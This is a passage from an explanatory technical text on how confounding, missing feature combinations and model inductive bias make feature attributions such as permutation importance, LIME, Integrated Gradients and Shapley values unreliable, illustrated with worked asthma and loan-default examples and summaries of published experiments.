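The model's lower predicted risk for patients with asthma is wrong for deciding whom to admit. Suppose the hospital starts giving ordinary care to every patient whose predicted risk is below 8%. All the patients with asthma then get ordinary care, and 200 out of 1,000 die instead of 50. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to compare patients with and without asthma under ordinary care, where asthma adds 0.81 to the log-odds of death. Intensive care subtracts 1.56 for patients with asthma, and the model learned only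 the sum of these two effects, −0.75.

Confounding and missing coverage both contribute to the error. To decide who should get intensive care, the hospital has to know how much the treatment helps. Asthma confounds the relationship between treatment and death because it affects both who gets treated and who dies. Comparing the 5% death rate of treated patients with the 10% rate of untreated patients suggests that intensive care prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients, but for patients with asthma it prevents 15. Removing this confounding would require comparing treated and untreated patients with asthma, and the records contain no untreated ones.

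The model also has no column for treatment, but adding one would not solve the problem, because treatment and asthma would have the same value in every row, as the missed payment and the reminder letter do in the loan data. Any two weights that add up to −0.75 would fit equally well, including the true weights of +0.81 for asthma and −1.56 for treatment, or −0.75 for asthma and zero for treatment.

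Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma "usually" went to intensive care, so the real data may include some who did not. But none of the 46 features in their dataset records this treatment, so an analyst could not identify those patients.

Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts could delete the asthma effect from the model or change it to a positive number. Deleting it in our example would give patients with asthma a predicted risk of 10%, still only half their risk under ordinary care. Choosing the right positive number requires medical knowledge or data from elsewhere.

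### Positivity

Statisticians often deal with a confounder by adjusting for it, which means comparing people who have the same value of the confounder and then averaging the results. Im and Cho give the formula

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σₓ P(X = x) × P(Y | A = a, X = x).

A is the action, Y is the outcome and X is the confounder. The expression do(A = a) means setting the action to a for everybody, regardless of who would normally receive it. The formula weights the outcome rate for each group x under action a by that group's share of the whole population.

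Suppose that 10% of the pneumonia patients have asthma, and we want to know the death rate if everyone received ordinary care. The formula gives

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × (death rate of patients with asthma under ordinary care).

The first term is 9%. The second contains a death rate that we can't estimate from the records. Since that rate must lie between 0% and 100%, the answer lies between 9% and 19%. With the true rate of 20%, the answer would be 11%. An analyst who reports a single number from these records has made an assumption about the missing patients, whether or not they state it.

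Adjustment works only under positivity, the condition that every value of a feature occurs with every setting of the other relevant variables. In symbols, P(A = a | X = x) must be greater than zero for every feature value a that we want to compare and every setting x found in the population. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) explains that without positivity, some people in one treatment group have no counterparts in the other, so we cannot reliably learn what would have happened to them under the other treatment.

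Positivity can also fail in practice when a combination is present but very rare. One method of adjustment weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received, given their other characteristics. If 1% of patients with asthma get ordinary care, each patient who does counts as 100 patients, and one unexpected death among them can change the result greatly. More data would help in this case, but if no patients with asthma get ordinary care, the weight would be 1/0 and there is no patient to apply it to.

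Ter-Minassian and colleagues propose a method that finds the groups without enough overlap and makes no estimate for them. This avoids unsupported estimates, but it can exclude the people the question is about. It would exclude everyone in our invented hospital, because all the patients with asthma received intensive care and all the others received ordinary care.

The lender has the same difficulty estimating the average effect of a missed payment, adjusted for employment. The additive and rival models differ only for the self-employed, who are a third of the borrowers. The adjusted effect is +4 in the additive model and ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × (−8) = 0 in the rival model.

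Some newer image classifiers adjust for confounders during training. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), for example, describes a chest X-ray method that does this with a causal model. Such a method still needs positivity. If all the positive images come from one archive and all the negative ones from another, adjusting for the archive is impossible because there are no positive and negative images from the same archive to compare.

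### Confounding when every combination is present

Confounding can make an attribution misleading even when the data have no gaps. If we consider only employed borrowers, the missed payment is the only remaining feature. Both of its values occur in the data, so there are no gaps, and its attribution is still +4.

Now suppose illness causes both missed payments and defaults, and the lender does not record illness. The numbers for 1,000 employed borrowers with a missed payment and 1,000 without might be as follows.

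| Missed payment | Ill borrowers | Defaults among the ill | Other borrowers | Defaults among the others | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 975 | 90% | 25 | 10% | 88% |
| No | 25 | 90% | 975 | 10% | 12% |

In this example, a missed payment makes no difference to the risk once we know whether the borrower is ill. Paying the bill for a borrower would not lower their risk, even though the missed payment has an attribution of +4.

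Collecting more loans would not reveal this, but adding a column for illness would. All four combinations of illness and missed payment occur, so positivity holds and we can adjust for illness. Half of these 2,000 borrowers are ill, so the adjusted default rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, with or without a missed payment. The adjustment depends on the two groups of 25, because if every ill borrower had missed a payment and no other borrower had, the illness column would be identical to the missed-payment column and would not help.

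Adding a column can also change an attribution without showing which version is right. In an example from Im and Cho, a university admits 40% of its male applicants and 25% of its female applicants. Natural science admits 80% of men and 46% of women, while social science admits 4% of men and 20% of women. The data include all four combinations of sex and department. These figures imply that about 47% of the men applied to natural science, compared with 19% of the women. If equal numbers of men and women applied, adjusting for department gives admission rates of about 29% for both, and the 15-percentage-point gap almost disappears.

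Whether to adjust for department depends on the question, because an applicant's sex may influence which department they choose. Someone who wants to know whether departments treat men and women differently should look within each department, where the gaps are large and run in opposite directions. The overall relationship between sex and admission includes the effect of department choice, so it should be measured without adjusting for department.

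The UK chest X-rays are a real example of confounding without an empty cell. Radiographers normally pass the beam from the patient's back to the front, but they reverse it for patients who are in isolation or too ill to get into position. Harkness and colleagues found both beam directions with both diagnoses, but 83% of the positive training images were front-to-back, compared with 65% of the negative ones. This works out to about 47% of front-to-back images being positive, compared with 25% of the others, so the beam's direction alone carried information about the diagnosis. The best model also produced more false alarms on front-to-back images from Leeds, whose hospitals had contributed no training data.

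## What does a trained model do with combinations it never saw?

A trained model's predictions for combinations missing from its training data come from the inductive bias of the learning method. Common methods differ in this bias, and in the loan example the difference is enough to reverse the sign of an attribution.

### Three ways to fill the empty cell

Suppose the lender fits three standard models to the same loans. The first is the additive logistic regression, which predicts log-odds of +4 for a self-employed borrower with a missed payment. The other two are decision trees, which use yes/no questions to sort borrowers into groups and make the same prediction for everyone in a group.

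One tree splits first on whether the borrower missed a payment. All the borrowers who missed one are employed, so the tree can't split them further by employment, and it predicts +2 for the whole group. A self-employed applicant with a missed payment falls into this group and also gets +2. The other tree splits first on whether the borrower is self-employed. None of the self-employed borrowers missed a payment, so this tree predicts 0 for everyone who is self-employed, including the applicant.

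| Model | Log-odds for the missing combination | Default rate | Effect of a missed payment for the self-employed | Effect of self-employment for people with a missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive logistic regression | +4 | 98% | +4 | +2 |
| Tree that asks about missed payments first | +2 | 88% | +2 | 0 |
| Tree that asks about employment first | 0 | 50% | 0 | −2 |

All three models fit the loans exactly. A bank might well use any of them, whereas the rival model with an interaction of −12 was hard to believe. For people with a missed payment, self-employment raises the predicted risk in the logistic regression, makes no difference in one tree and lowers the risk in the other.

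A typical tree-growing algorithm tries each question and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from other borrowers. Here it would start with missed payments, because employment alone doesn't separate them. Half of the self-employed borrowers defaulted, and so did half of the employed ones (the average of 12% and 88%). A random forest averages many trees and usually considers only a random selection of features for each question, so some of its trees can start with employment instead. If half of its trees did, it would predict a default rate of 69% for the missing combination, a log-odds of about +0.8.

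### Penalties depend on how the features are coded

A penalty on the squared weights splits the credit equally between a missed payment and a reminder letter only if the two columns use the same scale. Suppose creditors always send two letters after a missed payment, and the lender records the number of letters. The weights a for the missed payment and b for each letter must now satisfy a + 2b = 4, and the sum of their squares is smallest when a = 0.8 and b = 1.6. Relative to a borrower with neither, the missed payment gets an attribution of +0.8 and the letters get 2 × 1.6 = +3.2.

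How the features are coded can also change the prediction for a missing combination. Suppose the lender adds the product of self-employment and missed payment to the logistic regression, with a penalty on all the weights except the constant. The penalty is so weak that it only affects the choice between models that fit equally well. If each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the product is zero for every loan, so the penalty sets its weight to zero. The model then predicts +4 for the missing combination, as before.

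Now suppose the lender codes yes as +1 and no as −1. The additive model has weights of 1 for self-employment, 2 for a missed payment and 0 for the product, and their squares add up to 5. The following model also fits every loan, and its squared weights add up to only 2, the smallest possible total:

log-odds of default = (missed payment) − (self-employed) × (missed payment).

For a self-employed person with a missed payment, this gives 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The same loans and the same penalty now lead to a predicted default rate of 50% instead of 98%.

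### Which features do neural networks rely on?

Neural networks have inductive biases too, but they are harder to work out by hand. Scimeca and colleagues measured them by training networks on images in which several features predicted the label equally well. Others had built similar datasets, but this study focused on which features the networks would use and why.

The images showed simple computer-drawn shapes. Colour, shape, scale and orientation had three values each, and any given colour always came with the same shape, scale and orientation, so the training set contained only 3 of the 81 possible combinations. The shape's position varied at random.

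To find out which features a network used, the researchers tested it on all the combinations and scored its answers against four sets of labels, one for each feature. A network that uses only colour scores 100% against the colour labels and 33.3% against the shape labels, because the two sets of labels agree on a third of the combinations.

They tested a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20), which applies small filters across the image, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches. They trained each one ten times from different random starting weights. All three scored close to 100% against the colour labels. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored 33.3% against the other labels, so they used almost nothing but colour. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label,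 scale became the main feature.

An accurate attribution for the feed-forward network would therefore give nearly all the credit to colour, although colour was no more informative than shape in the training data.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no single feature dominated. The researchers conclude that networks tend to rely on skin colour, but the experiment didn't separate skin colour from other visible differences between the ethnic groups. The networks also labelled the training combinations with 100% accuracy, and the three features did not fully explain this accuracy. The researchers suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled feature. An attribution restricted to age, gender and ethnicity would miss it.

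### Is colour simpler than shape?

Scimeca and colleagues explain these preferences by simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Earlier theoretical work suggests that if we choose a network's weights at random, the probability of getting f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where a and b are constants and a > 0. Few of the possible weight settings therefore produce complex functions, and training is more likely to end at a simple one.

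No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers used a substitute. They trained ResNet20 networks of different sizes and recorded how many weights a network needed to label the training images by a given feature with less than 1% error.

| Feature | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

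ResNet20 used the features in this same order, but with only four features, a random order would match one time in 24. The measure also depends on the type of network, so it shows which features are simple for ResNet20 rather than simple in general.

In a more direct test, the researchers took networks that relied on a particular feature, shifted their weights by a random amount and trained them again on the three original combinations. Networks that relied on colour still did so after large shifts, while networks that relied on another feature moved towards colour as the shifts got larger. This suggests that a much larger region of the possible weights leads to reliance on colour than to reliance on other features. But networks that relied on shape withstood larger shifts than those that relied on scale, even though scale had ranked above shape in the first experiment, so the results match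 the theory only approximately.

More images of the same combinations do little to change what a network learns. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a larger network, ResNet-50, to name two features of each image, using three of the nine combinations for training. They used up to 30,000 images for two of the datasets and up to 120,000 for another two. Even with four times as many images, accuracy remained 60–80% lower on new combinations than on the training combinations.

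### Same predictions, different attributions

Differences in inductive bias also appear in models of real tabular data. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) asked whether models that make the same predictions also have the same attributions. The study covered 24 datasets from fields including medicine, credit and criminal justice. For each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, each with three random seeds.

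The comparison used only the test examples that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the total. For each example, Thackshanaramana computed the models' SHAP attributions and compared the feature rankings from each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. This gave 93,510 pairwise comparisons.

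| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 0.676 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.415 |

For 35.4% of all pairs, the correlation was below 0.5. In a subset of 20 datasets, at least one of the models' three most important features differed in 76.8% of comparisons.

In one of the datasets, the models use census records to predict whether a person has a high income. Thackshanaramana examined 200 people whom XGBoost and logistic regression classified the same way. The top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, but years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag one model and pass the other, although both made the same decisions about all 200 people.

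These results show that the choice of model can greatly change an attribution, but they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from missing combinations, because Thackshanaramana did not vary coverage. Tree-based models can also represent interactions that an additive logistic regression can't, so the two could disagree even if every combination were common. In datasets with more than 50 features, their mean correlation fell to 0.287. More features mean more missing combinations, but also more chances for correlated features to swap places in the ranking.

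The models' predictions were also less alike than they may seem, because two models put a borrower in the same class even if one gives a 51% chance of default and the other gives 99%. SHAP divides up the numerical output, so some of the disagreement between their attributions may come from different outputs rather than different explanations of the same output.

Thackshanaramana argues that randomness in training plays no part in the gap, because XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly. This is weak evidence, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the models were probably identical. In a further comparison, the mean correlation was 0.552 between two neural networks and 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based model. For neural networks, random starting weights therefore seem to matter almost as much as the type of model. Thackshanaramana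 acknowledges that this result doesn't fit neatly with the paper's main claim.

### When is the prediction right?

The logistic regression's +4 would be right if the effects of employment and missed payments were additive. Unless it is lucky, any correct prediction for a missing combination relies on some assumption like this. Uselis and colleagues give a precise assumption under which a few combinations are enough to predict the rest correctly.

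A network represents an image internally as a list of numbers. Uselis and colleagues call the representations *linearly factored* if the list for a red square is always the sum of one list for "red" and another for "square", and likewise for every other colour and shape. Writing r for a representation, we can then work out a missing combination from three others:

r(red, circle) = r(red, square) − r(blue, square) + r(blue, circle).

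The additive model fills the loan table's empty cell the same way. It takes the log-odds for self-employed borrowers without a missed payment, subtracts those for employed borrowers without one, and adds those for employed borrowers with one, which gives 0 − (−2) + 2 = +4.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representations are linearly factored, meaning each is a sum of one vector per feature value, two training combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that recognises both features in every other combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, the training set would need only 20 of the 100 combinations. The proof also requires the vectors for the different values to be almost entirely independent of one another. For n colours and n shapes, they must span 2n − 1 dimensions, so the representation must have at least that many.

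The training combinations also have to be linked. Suppose red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with stars and hearts. Each value then occurs in two combinations, but we can't get the representation of a red star by adding and subtracting those of the training combinations.

The theorem does not show that training will produce linearly factored representations. When Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch, representations became strongly factored only when the training set contained more than about 75% of the combinations. At that point, a sum of separate lists accounted for over 80% of the variation in the representations, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% for most datasets. With 25–75% of the combinations, accuracy on new ones was only about 60–80%. These figures are optimistic, because they used the test combinations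 to choose which stage of training to evaluate.

They also tested large models, including CLIP and DINOv2, that other groups had trained on many images. When they estimated the separate lists from two combinations per value, the best model for each dataset recognised at least one feature with over 90% accuracy in new combinations, but no model was perfect. Training on varied images had apparently produced part of the structure that the theorem assumes.

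The researchers in these experiments knew the correct answer for every missing combination, because a red object is red whatever its shape. In the loan example, the lender doesn't know how often self-employed people with a missed payment default. The two features may interact, so a model could recognise both perfectly and still predict the wrong default rate.

### How many combinations are enough?

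In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for diffusion models. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to draw a requested shape in a requested colour, using four shapes and eight colours. Each training set had about 15,000 images, but some sets included more combinations than others. The researchers then requested the missing combinations and counted an image as correct only if both the shape and the colour were right.

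| Training combinations | Average number of colours per shape | Accuracy on missing combinations | Standard deviation across three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 (25%) | 2 | 38.4% | 38.4 points |
| 16 of 32 (50%) | 4 | 89.6% | 18.0 points |
| 24 of 32 (75%) | 6 | 100% | 0 points |

Increasing the number of combinations helped even though each one then had fewer images. At 25% coverage, the three runs differed so much that the average is a poor guide to what any one model will do.

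The percentage of combinations in the training set is also not enough to predict accuracy reliably. With eight shapes and sixteen colours, a model trained on 25% of the combinations got every missing one right, though this result comes from a single run. Each shape came with four colours on average in that training set, compared with two in the smaller experiment at the same percentage. Accuracy was 100% in all the experiments where each shape came with at least six colours on average. But the total number of training combinations explained the results almost as well as the average number of colours per shape, and twelve experiments are too few to tell which matters more.

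The results also varied with the features. A separate set of models, trained on 11 of the 32 colour and shape combinations, got the shape right in 93.2% of images and the colour right in 94.5%, far above the 38.4% in the table, though these models trained for more passes through the data and the researchers scored the two features separately.

Greater coverage did not help the model combine shape with number of objects. Even with 75% of the combinations in the training set, the shapes were right in only 10% of images, mostly because objects touched and merged. Size and shape were also hard to combine. Sethi and colleagues suggest this is because the same radius setting looks different for a circle and a triangle. Accuracy on missing combinations therefore depends on whether a feature looks much the same across combinations.

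### Covering every pair

With three or more features, a training set can include every pair of values without including every complete combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a training set with a simulated robot arm. Each task was to pick up one of four objects, put it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

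There are 48 pairs: 16 of object and container, 16 of object and button, and 16 of container and button. Each task covers three pairs, so 16 tasks can cover every pair exactly once. One way to choose them is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3 and use the tasks where the button's number is the remainder when the sum of the object's and container's numbers is divided by 4.

A robot controller trained on 16 such tasks, which together covered every pair, succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. One trained on all 64 tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded in 78.6%.

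Wang and colleagues also trained a controller on four tasks that together covered every object, container and button, but only four of the 64 combinations. The first task used object 0, container 0 and button 0, the second used object 1, container 1 and button 1, and so on. The controller did well on these tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded in 54.7% of attempts at those 60. It had now been trained on them, so this figure doesn't measure success on unseen combinations. But a controller trained from scratch on the same number of demonstrations did much worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original controller had learned the movements, and that its main problem was selecting them from unfamiliar instructions.

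Pair coverage worked well here partly because each stage of the task depends mostly on one instruction. The object determines what to pick up, the container determines where to put it, and the button determines what to press. In another experiment, the robot had to place two objects in different containers, but the instructions named only the second container, so the correct first move depended on an instruction for a later stage. With the number of training tasks held constant, success on new tasks fell as the training set covered fewer pairs of first object and second container. Wang and colleagues add that longer tasks may require training sets that cover larger groups of instructions.

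All these results come from simulation. The researchers also trained a controller on human demonstrations of a similar task, using 9 of 27 combinations. Its success rates were similarly low for trained and new combinations, at about 12% and 13%.

Covering every pair of feature values once would not be enough to determine the interactions in a model like the lender's. Suppose the lender had three features with four values each. Sixteen combinations could cover every pair once, providing 16 default rates. But a model with a main effect for each feature and an interaction for every pair of features has 37 free numbers: 1 constant, 9 for the main effects and 27 for the interactions. Many different interactions would therefore fit the 16 rates exactly. The same rates would be enough to determine an additive model, which has only 10 free numbers.

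### From correct outputs to attributions

If a model predicts accurately for combinations missing from its training data, we have more reason to trust attributions that use those predictions. But these experiments test whether a model names the right colour, draws the right shape or completes a task. An attribution depends on the size of the model's output, which these tests may not check.

Suppose the lender makes some trial loans to self-employed people with a missed payment, and 73% of them default, a log-odds of +1. The logistic regression predicted 98%, and the tree that splits on missed payments first predicted 88%. Both models pass if the lender checks only whether default was the more likely outcome. But for the self-employed, a missed payment adds 4 to the log-odds in the logistic regression and 2 in the tree, compared with only 1 in the trial loans. The lender would have to compare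 the predicted and observed default rates to find the error.

High average accuracy can also hide errors for particular features. In one of Uselis and colleagues' datasets of drawn shapes, accuracy on new combinations fell by only 3% for orientation but by much more for the other feature.

If every trial borrower who missed a payment also received a reminder letter, and no other trial borrower received one, then even accurate default rates for all four cells of the loan table would not separate the effect of the missed payment from that of the letter.

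## Which attribution methods depend on unseen combinations?

Many attribution methods use the model's predictions for missing combinations. To measure a feature's contribution, they replace some of an example's feature values with values from another example or a baseline, and record how the model's output changes. We call the altered example a hybrid input. For example, if we give a self-employed borrower the payment history of an employed borrower who missed a payment, the hybrid is a self-employed borrower with a missed payment. Both original borrowers are in the loan book, but it has no borrowers with that combination.

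Some hybrid inputs could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also includes gender would mean evaluating pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global attribution that Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. An analyst shuffles one feature's column, so that each example gets the value of a random other example, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives the formula

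importance of feature j = score on the original data − score after shuffling feature j.

Shuffling a feature is meant to break its link to the outcome, but it also breaks its links to the other features. After we shuffle the missed-payment column of the loan book, about one record in nine describes a self-employed borrower with a missed payment.

To work out the effect, we can measure importance as the average squared change in the predicted log-odds. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that permutation importance with squared error reduces to this kind of average if the model predicts perfectly. Let v be the model's log-odds for the empty cell. Shuffling the missed-payment column changes the log-odds by 4 in a third of the records and by v in a ninth of them, so the importance is 16/3 + v²/9. The same reasoning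 gives 4/3 + (v − 2)²/9 for employment.

| Model | v | Importance of missed payment | Importance of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive logistic regression | +4 | 7.11 | 1.78 |
| Tree that asks about missed payments first | +2 | 5.78 | 1.33 |
| Tree that asks about employment first | 0 | 5.33 | 1.78 |
| Rival model | −8 | 12.44 | 12.44 |

A missed payment is four times as important as employment in the additive model, but the two are equally important in the rival model. There, 89% of employment's importance comes from the one record in nine that falls in the empty cell.

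The problem is more severe when one feature is calculated from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* describes data from telescopes that photograph flashes of light in the atmosphere. The features include each image's size, width and length, and its density, which is log₁₀(size/(width × length)). An image with a size of 1,000, a width of 2 and a length of 5 has a density of 2. If shuffling changes the width to 4 but leaves the density at 2 instead of 1.7, no real image could produce the resulting record.

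### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. For each value of the feature, the analyst sets every row of the data to that value, leaves the other columns alone and averages the predictions. In symbols,

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(row i with the feature set to x),

where f is the model and N is the number of rows.

Setting the missed-payment column to "yes" for the whole loan book moves the self-employed third of the borrowers into the empty cell. The average log-odds are then (4 + v)/3, compared with −4/3 when we set the column to "no", so the plot rises by (8 + v)/3. The rise is 3.33 and 2.67 for the two trees. For the additive model and the rival it is 4 and 0, the same as their effects adjusted for employment. The rival's plot is flat because its opposite effects for employed and self-employed borrowers cancel out.

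An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this cancellation by drawing a separate line for each borrower. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing the line solid only where the data support the value, but they warn against averaging just the solid parts. In the loan book, that average would be −1.33 for borrowers without a missed payment and +2 for those with one, a rise of 3.33. This understates the effect among employed borrowers, which is 4, because the self-employed contribute to the first figure but not to the second.

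### LIME

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to the original model's behaviour near the example. It creates altered copies of the example, runs the original model on them and gives more weight in the fit to copies closer to the example. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

Hooker and Mentch write that LIME does not suffer from extrapolation, because it uses the model's behaviour close to the data. This is reasonable if the features are continuous and LIME changes them only slightly, but a yes/no feature cannot be changed slightly.

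Suppose we use LIME for a self-employed applicant with no missed payment. The copies cover all four combinations, and each changed feature halves a copy's weight. The copies that remain self-employed have two thirds of the total weight, and the employed ones have the other third. Among the self-employed, a missed payment changes the log-odds by v, and among the employed it changes them by 4, so LIME's attribution for having a missed payment is

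⅔ × v + ⅓ × 4.

This is +4 for the additive model and −4 for the rival.

Making the explanation more local increases its dependence on v, because the empty cell is one change away from this applicant, while employed borrowers with a missed payment, whose default rate the lender knows, are two changes away. If each changed feature divides the weight by 10 instead of 2, the rival's attribution becomes −6.9.

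### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients is a method for models with gradients, such as neural networks. It follows a path from a baseline x′ to the example x. Sarpong and Commey give the usual path, a straight line with the points x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 to 1. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path).

The attributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the example and the baseline.

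We can apply this to the lender's models by replacing the rival's interaction weight of −12 with a number c. Setting c = 0 gives the additive model, and the prediction for the empty cell is v = 4 + c. Let the baseline be an employed borrower with a missed payment and the example a self-employed applicant without one. The midpoint of the path is then a person who is half self-employed and has half a missed payment. The attributions are v/2 for employment and −2 − v/2 for payment history, which gives +2 and −4 in the additive model but −4 and +2 in the rival. The signs reverse even though both ends of the path are in the training data and the path never reaches the empty cell.

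Even data from all four cells would not determine these attributions. Consider adding this term to the additive model:

12 × (self-employed) × (1 − self-employed) × (missed payment).

It is zero for every possible borrower, because the self-employed entry is always 0 or 1, but it is nonzero between those values and changes the attributions from +2 and −4 to +4 and −6.

Methods that use only the gradient at the example itself create no hybrid inputs, but they can miss important behaviour. Hooker and Mentch describe a model whose output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold far from any observed example. The gradient is small at every example, so the feature appears to matter little even if the predictions on either side of the threshold are very different.

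### Marginal Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an attribution, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Calculating Shapley values requires the model's output when only some of the features are "present", so we need a rule for filling in the values of the others.

A marginal Shapley value fills in the absent features from a set of background examples, without regard to the features it keeps. If x is the example and S is the set of features kept, the value of S is

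val(S) = average over background examples z of f(x_S, z_rest),

where (x_S, z_rest) is the hybrid that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. The attribution of feature i is its average contribution when it joins the features already present:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the total number of features. With two features, the formula averages the feature's contribution when it is added first and when it is added second. Conditional Shapley values use the same formula but fill in the absent features from examples with the same values for the kept features.

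The next example is the self-employed applicant with no missed payment, with the three observed cells weighted equally as background. This applicant is ordinary, since a third of the loan book has the same feature values and every model correctly predicts log-odds of 0.

| Features kept from the applicant | Inputs to the model | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | The three observed cells | 0 |
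| Employment | Self-employed without a missed payment (twice), self-employed with one (once) | v/3 |
| Payment history | Employed without a missed payment (twice), self-employed without one (once) | −4/3 |
| Both | The applicant | 0 |

One hybrid lands in the empty cell. It combines the applicant's self-employment with the payment history of an employed borrower who missed a payment. The attribution of employment is

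½ × (v/3 − 0) + ½ × (0 − (−4/3)) = (2 + v/2)/3.

The applicant's log-odds equal the background average, so the two attributions must add up to zero, and payment history's attribution is the negative of the other feature's.

| Model | v | Employment | Payment history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive logistic regression | +4 | +1.33 | −1.33 |
| Tree that asks about missed payments first | +2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
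| Tree that asks about employment first | 0 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Rival model | −8 | −0.67 | +0.67 |

Even for a kind of applicant that appears in the training data, the sign of an attribution can therefore depend on a cell with no training rows. For this applicant, the sign reverses when v falls below −4, which corresponds to a default rate of about 2%. The two trees and the logistic regression give the same sign, but the attribution for employment is twice as large in the logistic regression as in the tree that splits on employment first.

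This dependence varies by borrower. For an employed borrower with no missed payment, no hybrid falls in the empty cell, so the attributions are −0.67 for employment and −1.33 for payment history in every model. For an employed borrower with a missed payment, the attribution for employment is −v/6, which is −0.67 in the additive model and +1.33 in the rival model.

Dependence on unseen combinations also varies with the background. If the background includes only borrowers without a missed payment, half employed and half self-employed, our applicant's attributions are +1 for employment and 0 for payment history, whatever v is. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, stress that different backgrounds define different Shapley values, so the choice of background partly determines what the analyst is measuring. They also show that reruns can disagree when the background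 is a small random sample. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, two runs with the same model shared none of their top three features.

The number of hybrids grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of features to keep, so a full calculation for one person using 100 background examples would need over 100 million inputs, nearly all of them hybrids. Software usually samples from these inputs, and analysts rarely look at any of them.

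### Correlated features

Hybrids also cause trouble when features are strongly correlated, because a hybrid can fall far from the data even if no cell of a table is empty. Hooker and Mentch showed this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation parameter of 0.9. Plotted on a square, the examples cluster around the diagonal from bottom left to top right. After we shuffle one feature, the points fill the whole square, including the corners that were empty before.

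In their simplest experiment, the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. They trained random forests on 200 examples and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ near the diagonal, but on both features away from it.

The reason is the same as for the two trees in the loan example. In the corner where x₁ is near 1 and x₂ is near 0, the correct prediction is about 1. A tree that separates this corner by x₁ predicts the average of nearby examples with a high x₁, which is close to 1. A tree that separates it by x₂ predicts the average of examples with a low x₂, and since these also have a low x₁, the prediction is close to 0. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction is somewhere in between. Shuffling x₂ therefore changes the predictions, and x₂ appears important.

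Neural networks' predictions, by contrast, varied much more from one network to another in the empty corners than near the data. This variation also made features seem more important.

A larger experiment tested the effect on rankings. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated. Both had a weight of 1, as did three other features. With no correlation, the rankings from random forests, neural networks and linear regression were all correct. With a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from the forests and neural networks put x₁ and x₂ above the three features with the same weight, and frequently above a feature with a weight of 1.2. More data removed this error when the correlation was low but only reduced it when the correlation was high.

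Linear regression kept the correct ranking in both cases. Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation importance of a feature in a linear model fitted by least squares is

2 × (weight)² × Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where the xᵢ are the feature's values and x̄ is their mean. Nothing in this formula depends on the feature's correlation with other features. The formula also gives the additive model's values of 7.11 and 1.78 in the loan example, if we divide by the number of loans.

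A linear model still makes predictions for the empty corners. These predictions were right because the true relationship was linear, so the weights that fit the diagonal also applied elsewhere.

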